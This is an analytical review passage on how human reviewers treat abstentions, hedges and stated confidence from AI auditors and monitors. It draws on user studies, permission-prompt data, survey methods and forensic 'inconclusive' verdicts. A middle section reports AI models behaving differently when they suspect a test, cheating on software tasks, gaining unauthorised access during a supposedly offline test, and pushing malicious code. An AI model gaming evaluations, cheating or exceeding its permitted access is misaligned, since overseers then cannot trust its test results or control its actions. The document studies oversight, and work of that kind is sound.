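Abstaining can also change how people treat the auditor's next verdict. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. The AI advised one group on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, and then saw "No advice available" on two decisions that the researchers had picked at random. Everyone then received advice on the last two decisions.

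| Participants | Accepted the later advice, AI always advised | Accepted the later advice, AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The increase among self-rated experts mostly reflects a decline among experts whose AI never abstained. Before any abstention, both groups of experts accepted corrections to wrong answers at similar rates. Acceptance then fell from 57% to 41% where the AI kept advising, and stayed above 60% where it sometimes abstained. The small drop among other participants could be due to chance. Actual accuracy did not predict who responded this way, so the response depended on how skilled people believed they were.

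Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to reduced mental effort, since the experts had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement. Experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points.

All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting it was never a mistake. But an auditor's definite verdicts are sometimes wrong, and a reviewer who accepts more of them because the auditor seems selective could let more errors through. The study also did not report whether people chose well on the two decisions without advice, which is the main question for an "unknown" verdict.

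### People who review AI outputs and agents

No published experiment appears to test how people respond to "unknown" verdicts in an audit of an AI system. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues comes closest, because its later stages gave raters the sentences the AI was least sure about, along with different parts of the AI's work. It did not compare raters who knew that the AI had deferred with raters who did not know.

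Showing raters only the AI's search results and quoted evidence worked best. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did no harm on those it had misjudged. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgement raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones where it was wrong. Once raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, judgement and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

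Together with the wildlife study, this suggests that an "unknown" should come with the evidence the auditor gathered, but without its tentative verdict. A team could still sort the queue by the auditor's probability of harm and hide that probability from the person who judges each case.

Passing only the doubtful cases to a person does not necessarily make that person more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model cleared eight actions and escalated ten, including all seven that overstepped, so overreach made up 70% of this group's prompts, compared with 39% for the group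 that reviewed everything. Yet the group with escalation approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% for the group that reviewed everything. Yan did not test this difference, and it may be due to chance, but there is no sign that escalation worked as a warning. The prompts described each action in the same words for both groups, so they did not explain the risk more fully when an action was escalated.

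A third group in the study wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions referred to them. The comparison with the other groups is imperfect, because these people saw only the actions their own rules referred to them. Yan concludes that "ask" is "not a neutral compromise". Like "unknown", it seems cautious but protects people only if someone makes a good decision later.

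Reviewers may also fail to notice when they do not know. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw work by AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success in finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A reviewer told "unknown" could therefore replace it with a confident verdict without having better evidence. It might help if the auditor also stated what evidence would settle the case, so that the reviewer could check whether they had found it.

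### When too many cases reach the reviewer

The clinicians and the financial decision-makers had to decide every case anyway, so when the AI abstained they lost its advice but had no extra cases to review. In most audits, an "unknown" adds work, because nobody would otherwise have looked at that run. The amount depends on how often the auditor abstains. Bondi and colleagues set their system to defer on 1% of photographs, which they estimate leaves people about 1,000 of 109,000 to review each month, or at most three hours of work instead of about 300. An auditor that abstained 69% of the time, as GPT-5.4-nano did on the harder logic problems, would leave them about 75,000 of the 109,000.

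The best evidence on how the number of requests affects reviewers comes from coding agents that ask permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. This alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably safe. But Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands. According to the website Hyrax's account of that test, people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 89%, and its rate stayed flat throughout sessions, which suggests that the later commands were not simply harder to recognise.

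Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with its own classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. Still, the figures are low enough to matter for any policy of sending doubtful cases to people. Under the modelled losses used earlier, escalating to reviewers who miss 86% of harmful cases never gives the lowest loss, even if they raise no false alarms.

Permission prompts are an imperfect comparison because they interrupt people who want to finish their own work, whereas an audit reviewer's job is to look for problems. But people who are careful in one part of a job may not be careful in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved some kind of action without close review.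 The figure for the others was 67%, which was not significantly different. Knowing about the danger evidently isn't enough to prevent this, since 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who did not.

Fatigue is only one reason people review prompts poorly. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping review because they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed choice. Reviewers facing a queue of "unknown"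 verdicts with no explanation would be similarly uninformed.

Giving people something concrete to check may help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several of the riskier kinds of action without close review. This is a correlation, and careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect changes and to review actions closely. An oversight team can test its reviewers by mixing known harmful runs in with the runs the auditor abstained on and recording what share the reviewers catch as the queue grows. If that share falls, the team needs more reviewers or an auditor that abstains less often.

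## How people read hedges, middle ratings and stated confidence

An auditor can also give an answer but signal doubt by hedging ("I'm not sure, but"), picking the middle of a rating scale, or stating its confidence as a number. These signals help a reviewer only if they make the reviewer doubt wrong verdicts more than right ones.

### Hedges in answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the internet, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For two of those groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"), depending on the group. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge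 did not indicate whether the answer was right.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Right answers | Desire to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy compared with no hedges. The changes with impersonal hedges were smaller and could be due to chance. People without the AI were the most accurate, because its wrong answers misled the others.

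Nearly half of the benefit of first-person hedges came from questions where the answer had no hedge. People who saw first-person hedges were right on 75.7% of questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% of those without, compared with 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge. Seeing some hedges may have made people more careful with all of the system's answers.

On individual answers, hedges also did some harm:

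| Hedge | AI's answer | People right without the hedge | People right with the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | Right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First-person | Wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | Right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal | Wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

The gains outweigh the losses only because this AI was wrong so often. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, random first-person hedges would do more harm than good once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 57%. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, but most auditors are probably accurate enough for random hedges to do more harm than good.

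Hedges are more useful when they mark errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether an AI had placed puzzle pieces correctly. When the researchers put hedges on the wrong placements, people got better at telling correct placements from incorrect ones. An exploratory group saw hedges triggered by the model's own uncertainty, which only weakly predicted its errors, and this group showed no similar improvement. Both kinds of hedge made the AI seem much less confident, so people noticed the hedges even when they didn't help.

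The wording of a hedge also affected how people explained it. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system had hedged, 21% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's own limits, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. Those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. An auditor that writes "it is unclear whether the agent had permission" may therefore lead a reviewer to think the record is ambiguous when the auditor failed to understand it.

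Small differences in wording can also affect how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested different opening phrases in a simulated trivia task. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's". The reported percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance. Still, an auditor that varies its phrasing for style could unintentionally change how much people rely on its findings.

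### What readers miss in an explanation

Readers often cannot tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each was right. The models' internal probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates did so 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

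Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers compared long explanations, short ones, and bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance. A long audit report could therefore make a weak finding look stronger.

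Matching the hedge to the model's internal probability ("not sure" when it was low, "sure" when it was high) made people's estimates more accurate. The researchers varied the hedges independently of the probabilities and then kept only the responses where the two happened to match, so nobody was shown a matched set.

Even then, participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most knew too little about the topics. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A reviewer who learns that a verdict is doubtful likewise needs another source of evidence, such as the original log.

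Some ways of showing doubt may discourage people from looking for evidence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that one structured display of uncertainty made people click fewer links and run fewer searches, though they agreed with the AI no more often. Marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more. A detailed display may make readers think somebody has already checked the answer. In Kim and colleagues' study, by contrast, people who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

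In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but explaining its uncertainty did not affect their confidence. An explanation may still help reviewers know what to look for.

### Learning to correct a stated number

A number is more precise than a hedge, but AI systems are often overconfident. People can learn to correct for this with enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's answer to a visual question and its stated confidence, then asked whether the AI was right. The question had no real answer, so the confidence score was the only clue. Each person made 50 judgements and learned after each one whether it was correct.

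| How the AI stated its confidence | Accuracy in the first 10 judgements | Accuracy in the last 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Well centred | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

To describe the learning, Li and Steyvers used the equation

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The number b represents general trust in the AI, and w represents how strongly a person responds to changes in its confidence. With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 on average, while w rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. With these averages, a person would at first treat a stated 60% as about a 70% chance of being right, and by the end as about 32%. A stated 80% would go from about 80% to about 88%. People did not simply subtract a fixed amount from every score.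 They learned where the AI's scores began to mean something.

Reversed confidence was much harder. Over the last 20 judgements, 44% of people in that group were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. This matters for auditors because one of the activation oracles described earlier stated higher confidence, on average, when it was wrong.

The experiment was also easier than real oversight. Its confidence scores were so informative that an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time. By contrast, the agents that audited patient records gave a correct verdict higher confidence than a wrong one only 56% to 71% of the time. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, and audit reviewers may never find out whether a run they cleared was harmful. An oversight team should therefore correct the confidence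 scores before reviewers see them, or show reviewers how often the auditor has been right at each level of confidence.

### Middle ratings that hide ignorance

Survey researchers have long suspected that people choose a middle option when they have no opinion. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) tested this in *Middle alternatives revisited*. Interviewers asked 3,113 people in Britain one question each, about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. They then asked anyone who chose the middle option, such as "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied", whether they held a view "right in the middle" or had no real opinion. People who rejected both explained their choice in their own words.

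| Question | Middle answers that meant no opinion | Middle answers that were neutral | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Nanotechnology | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Genetically modified food | 69% | 26% | 5% |

On the European Commission, 30% of people chose the middle option and 29% volunteered that they did not know. After the follow-up, only about 5% turned out to be neutral, and just over half had no opinion. Sturgis and colleagues chose obscure topics on purpose, so that share would probably be lower on familiar ones. Still, the hidden "don't knows" affected their conclusions. Men and people interested in politics appeared significantly more favourable to the Commission when the researchers counted every middle answer as neutral, but not once they moved the hidden "don't knows" out.

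Adding a "don't know" option did not stop people from choosing the middle option to hide their ignorance. The researchers repeated two of the questions with new people and printed "don't know" on the answer card for half of them. On the Commission question, "don't know" answers rose by 7 percentage points, but the additional answers came from people who would otherwise have expressed a view. The middle option was as popular as before, and just as many people used it to hide their ignorance. The researchers attribute this to embarrassment, since people who hid their ignorance tended to report more interest in the subject than those who admitted it.

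An LLM judge does not feel this embarrassment, but a grading scheme that gives no credit for "unknown" could also lead it to give middle scores when evidence is missing. So even if the judge can answer "unknown", a 5 out of 10 may not always mean "balanced evidence". A developer can use the survey researchers' check and ask the judge, after each middle score, whether the evidence was balanced or missing. The judge's explanation could be wrong, as Ren and colleagues found with models' explanations of why they did not know something. The developer should therefore first try the question on cases where the cause is known, for example by removing the logs from some runs and adding conflicting messages to others.

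Explicit "don't know" answers also provide information that middle ratings don't. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) found that, across 161 survey questions, the share of people who said "don't know" explained about half the variation in average confidence among those who did answer. If auditors are similar, a high rate of "unknown" on one kind of case would be a reason to check the definite verdicts on that kind too.

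### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

A common objection is that readers will stop trusting a source that admits doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people. In the first, people read a figure for unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

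| What people read | Trust in the figure (1 to 7) | Trust in the report's writers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the first four experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and hardly changed trust in the source. A verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, which used a live BBC News article about unemployment, adding a range had no significant effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians. Expressing uncertainty never significantly increased trust.

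The verbal statement also gave less information, since "somewhat higher or lower" does not indicate how large the error might be, so the comparison does not show that words themselves are worse than numbers. Readers hardly registered the word "estimated" as a sign of doubt. When they were given ranges, one four times as wide as another did not make the figure seem significantly more uncertain. An auditor that reports "between 20% and 40% likely to be harmful" may therefore need to add whether that is unusually uncertain for a run of this kind.

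Some loss of trust is also appropriate. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges made people less keen to use the system but more accurate in their answers, and an AI that is wrong half the time deserves less trust. Satisfaction is an even worse guide than trust. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* that people preferred wrong answers to refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones. A developer that tuned an auditor to please its readers could train it to guess.

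Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* draws on Kim and colleagues' experiment to recommend first-person hedges. It advises developers to test them with users because such measures can backfire. Its examples include "I am 60% confident that", a wording the experiment did not include.

### From lay readers to audit staff

Nearly all the participants in these studies were members of the public who answered short questions in one session. Staff who review audits know more about AI systems, can request further evidence, and see the same auditor's wording every day. They may learn how reliable its hedged claims are, or they may stop noticing the hedges. Subject knowledge alone may not help much, because in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging the model's answers on it.

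Errors were also far more common in the AI experiments than harmful runs are likely to be in an audit. Suppose a monitor labels 10,000 runs harmless, and 100 of those labels are wrong. It hedges half of the wrong verdicts and 5% of the right ones. Reviewers then receive 545 hedged verdicts, 50 of them on harmful runs. The hedge is informative, because about 9% of the hedged runs are harmful, compared with 1% of all 10,000. That 9% is well above the 4% at which a review was worthwhile in the earlier example. But a reviewer would find nothing wrong in about ten of every eleven hedged runs, and could easily conclude from experience that the hedge means nothing.

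## What followed when auditors reported that they could not tell

Outside auditors have sometimes publicly told an AI developer that their tests could not settle a question. These auditors are organisations whose staff run largely automated tests, so their cases are only a rough guide to how people treat an "unknown" from a program. But these cases involve real decisions about whether to release a model.

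### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research looks for signs that AI models deceive people or pursue goals of their own. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published two months before Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that models were increasingly recognising when they were being tested. The rate had risen from 1% or 2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% with an experimental model.

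Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model often said it might be in a test. Apollo judged that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop. It declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in a summary for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on the model that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of Opus 4.6.

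Apollo could truthfully have reported only that it had found no egregious misalignment, but many readers would have found that more reassuring than the evidence justified. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one model in ten is seriously misaligned, and that a sound model behaves well in 98% of tests. A misaligned model behaves well in 50% of tests when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, and in 90% when it does.

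| Behaviour in the test | Chance of misalignment, no suspicion | Chance of misalignment, model suspects a test |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 9% |
| Bad | 74% | 36% |

If the model suspects a test, good behaviour lowers the probability that it is misaligned only from 10% to 9%, while bad behaviour still raises it to 36%. The model's suspicion is therefore a better reason to answer "unknown" after good behaviour than after bad behaviour.

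The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view after Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an AISI test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons this way. The 36% would be lower, though, if sound models also misbehave more when they think nothing is real.

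### What Anthropic reported and decided

Apollo's statement has its own section on page 119 of a system card of more than 200 pages. Anthropic introduced it by saying the work "did not yield conclusive results". The statement does not appear in the key findings, which take up about three pages, or in the list of outside assessments, which names AISI and Andon Labs. Leaving Apollo off that list is defensible because it gave no assessment, but someone who read only the summary would not learn that an outside tester had found its own tests uninformative.

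AISI handled a similar problem differently. In three working days of testing, it found no sabotage of safety research by Opus 4.6, but warned that the model might behave differently outside a test. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of AISI's interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier models, but this does not necessarily mean it was less aware of being tested. When AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models.

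Anthropic concluded that the risk of high-stakes misalignment remained low, and it released the model. It acknowledged that the model's awareness of being tested had a moderate effect on its behaviour, but did not think this was preventing the company from learning about important problems. It based this view on improved tests, tools that examine the model's internal activations, and the model's behaviour in real pilot use.

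One of Anthropic's experiments addressed the problem directly:

1. The researchers recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other an ordinary conversation.
2. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction associated with being tested.
3. They weakened that direction while the model went through the usual behavioural tests, and compared the results with those from weakening unrelated directions.

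Weakening one such direction made the model mention testing less often and misbehave moderately more, mainly by cooperating with harmful requests. In three tests of more extreme conduct (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers weakened.

This is better evidence than another clean test would have been, but the experiment did not completely remove the model's awareness of being tested. In the blackmail test, an activation oracle still found signs of it in a fairly high share of transcripts. That share is uncertain because Anthropic counted a transcript if the oracle mentioned testing at any of 50 sampled tokens. An oracle that wrongly mentioned testing at 2% of tokens, independently each time, would flag 64% of transcripts from a model with no such awareness.

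### What METR could not establish

Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage work in ways that lead to a catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed with the main conclusion that this risk is "very low but not negligible". Of the 15 claims METR gave its opinion on, it agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four, and marked one "Uncertain". The uncertain claim was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

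METR expected models to recognise many of the artificial scenarios, which would make the results uninformative unless Anthropic studied how this recognition affected behaviour. It also listed misconduct that the assessment had not caught. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs on one set of long software tasks. METR took this as a sign that other problems might remain undetected.

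METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR noted that the follow-up might have pressured them. Readers would have learned more about the uncertainty from the initial split of five to eleven than from the final count of zero.

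Anthropic responded to specific doubts of this kind. It answered more than two dozen questions and revised its report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. The doubt about hidden goals remained. Anthropic could veto publication, which limited METR's independence, but Anthropic's review led only to the rewording of one minor point.

METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model in February, so METR's agreement in March does not show that the decision was justified at the time.

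The lack of known incidents was also weaker evidence than it seemed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems in January, during a test that was supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic missed this in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, and found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The January incident does not contradict METR's remark, which concerned public use, but it shows that a serious event can go unnoticed for months.

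### Two readings of the decision

On one reading, Anthropic passed over Apollo's finding. The system card was public by 6 February, 13 days after Apollo first got access, so there was no time for the further experiments. Anthropic left the finding out of its summary and never explained why the awareness that defeated Apollo's tests did not equally weaken its own simulated tests.

On the other reading, Anthropic weighed the finding against better evidence. Apollo had said its work was not evidence either way, so that work gave Anthropic no reason to think the model was more dangerous than before. Anthropic had also run the activation experiment, reviewed thousands of transcripts and watched the model in real use. It published Apollo's statement in wording Apollo endorsed and said it wanted to pursue further testing with Apollo.

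Both readings fit the published documents, which show what Apollo reported, where Anthropic printed it, and that the release went ahead, but not whether the decision-makers discussed Apollo's statement or considered a delay. They had to judge whether further experiments were worth the wait, as with the missing log in the monitoring example, and Anthropic published no estimate of that. Anthropic addressed the general worry about test awareness in some detail, but not Apollo's specific conclusion.

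Nobody can know what Anthropic would have done if Apollo had instead given a best guess such as "probably aligned". That guess might have appeared in the summary as support for the release. Because Apollo refused, at least its name was not used to support a conclusion it had not reached.

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2

Later auditors continued to report what they could not establish. In May 2026, Apollo Research argued that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to address awareness that a model does not put into words. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Its best estimate was that the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By giving both statements, METR let readers see its judgement and how little testing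 supported it. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 the day METR published them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. By contrast, Apollo's inability to assess Opus 4.6 had no visible effect on the rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists as one of its limitations that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than Anthropic believes.

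A "low" risk rating is ambiguous. It can mean that Anthropic looked closely and found a small risk, or that it found almost none but could not check thoroughly.

Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security reported that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

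A high rate of suspicion does not show how much the suspicion changes behaviour. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the size or direction of the effect for Mythos 5.2. By Anthropic's own measure, awareness shaped that model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. peralice's experiment with Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, suggests the effect can be large.

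The same uncertainty applies to good test results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware that they were being tested. Counting the runs without misbehavior cannot show which explanation is right, but comparing runs where the models were aware of being tested with runs where they were not might.

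### When firearms examiners answer "inconclusive"

Crime laboratories have used "inconclusive" as an official verdict for decades. Examiners compare the marks a gun leaves on the bullets it fires to judge whether two bullets came from the same gun. They can report an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. Many use three grades of inconclusive: some agreement between the fine marks, too little evidence to judge, or some disagreement.

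The FBI and Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre, tested 173 firearms examiners on bullets and cartridge cases whose source the researchers knew. Monson, Smith and Peters (2023) published the results in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*. These are the examiners' verdicts on bullets.

| Verdict | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,076 | 20 |
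| Inconclusive, some agreement | 127 | 268 |
| Inconclusive, too little to go on | 125 | 848 |
| Inconclusive, some disagreement | 36 | 745 |
| Elimination | 41 | 961 |
| Total | 1,405 | 2,842 |

The error rate depends heavily on what happens to the inconclusives.

| Treatment of inconclusives | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) | 41 of 1,405 (2.9%) |
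| Left out | 20 of 981 (2.0%) | 41 of 1,117 (3.7%) |
| Counted as errors | 1,881 of 2,842 (66.2%) | 329 of 1,405 (23.4%) |

The published error rates were 0.66% and 2.87%. They are close to those in the first row because the researchers kept inconclusives in the total without counting them as errors. They differ slightly because the researchers' statistical model allows for differences between examiners.

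Each method can mislead. With the first, an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have a perfect record. The second gives the selective risk but doesn't show that examiners reached a definite verdict on only 35% of the bullets from different guns. The third treats declining to decide as being as bad as wrongly linking a suspect's gun to a crime.

An inconclusive verdict of "some disagreement" was almost as strong evidence that the bullets came from different guns as a definite elimination was. Examiners gave "some disagreement" about ten times as often for different guns as for the same gun, and a definite elimination about twelve times as often. Despite its name, "some agreement" was no evidence either way, because examiners gave it in about 9% of comparisons whether or not the bullets came from the same gun. A jury that took every inconclusive verdict to be neutral would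 overlook evidence favourable to a defendant.

Laboratory rules may explain part of this. Some laboratories do not let examiners rule out a gun based on fine marks when its general features match, so an examiner who sees clear differences must still answer "inconclusive" because of policy rather than a lack of knowledge.

### Whether an inconclusive can be wrong

Dror and Langenburg (2019) argue in *"Cannot Decide"* that only some inconclusive decisions are justified. If the marks are good enough for a conclusion, declining to reach one is a mistake, which forensic examiners may be tempted to make because nobody will prove them wrong. In *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, Dror and Scurich (2020) apply this to published error rates, objecting that studies make examiners look more accurate by never counting an inconclusive decision as an error. They want researchers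 to establish which comparisons really are inconclusive, for example by asking a panel of experts. A definite verdict on one of those comparisons would then also count as an error, even if it happened to be right.

Arkes and Koehler (2022) disagree in *Inconclusives and error rates in forensic science*. They use signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how much evidence they require before deciding. An examiner has one threshold for identification and another for elimination, and withholds judgement when the evidence falls between them, much as a program does under Chow's rule. An inconclusive is not a claim about whether the bullets share a source, so it cannot be false in the way an identification can. A cautious examiner may be less useful than a bold one but just as good at reading the marks.

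The dispute is largely about what examiners mean by "inconclusive." An examiner who means only "I am not reaching a conclusion" cannot be mistaken, but one who means "these marks do not permit a conclusion" is mistaken if other competent examiners could reach one from the same marks.

Examiners often disagree, which makes it hard to establish what the marks permit. In a second part of the FBI and Ames study, examiners received items that others had already judged. The second verdict matched the first in 67.3% of same-gun comparisons and 36.5% of different-gun comparisons, averaged over bullets and cartridge cases and with each grade of inconclusive counted separately. Many of the disagreements were between a definite verdict and an inconclusive one. A panel's majority view would therefore be an unreliable standard for many items.

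The examiners also knew they were in a study, as a model may detect that it is being tested. If they were more cautious than in ordinary casework, the study would understate the errors they make there. If in casework they would have turned 5% of the inconclusives on different guns into identifications, the false identifications would rise from 20 to 113, or 4% of the comparisons.

### Scoring an automated auditor's unknowns

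Unlike the forensic researchers, developers who test automated auditors can often decide in advance whether the evidence is sufficient. They can take runs with known answers and delete the decisive log from half of them. The auditor should then answer "unknown" only for the altered runs. Chatrath and colleagues similarly included patient records for which "indeterminate" was the correct answer.

The invented example below has 100 runs with intact logs and 100 with deleted ones. Each auditor gets one in ten of its definite verdicts wrong.

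| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" when the log was deleted | 90 | 50 |
| "Unknown" when the log was intact | 10 | 50 |
| Definite verdicts | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong definite verdicts | 10 | 10 |

The two auditors have the same error rate under all three ways of counting: 5% if unknowns count as correct, 10% if the developer leaves them out, and 55% if they count as errors. Only the first two rows show that auditor A usually recognises when the evidence is missing, while auditor B answers "unknown" just as often when the log is there.

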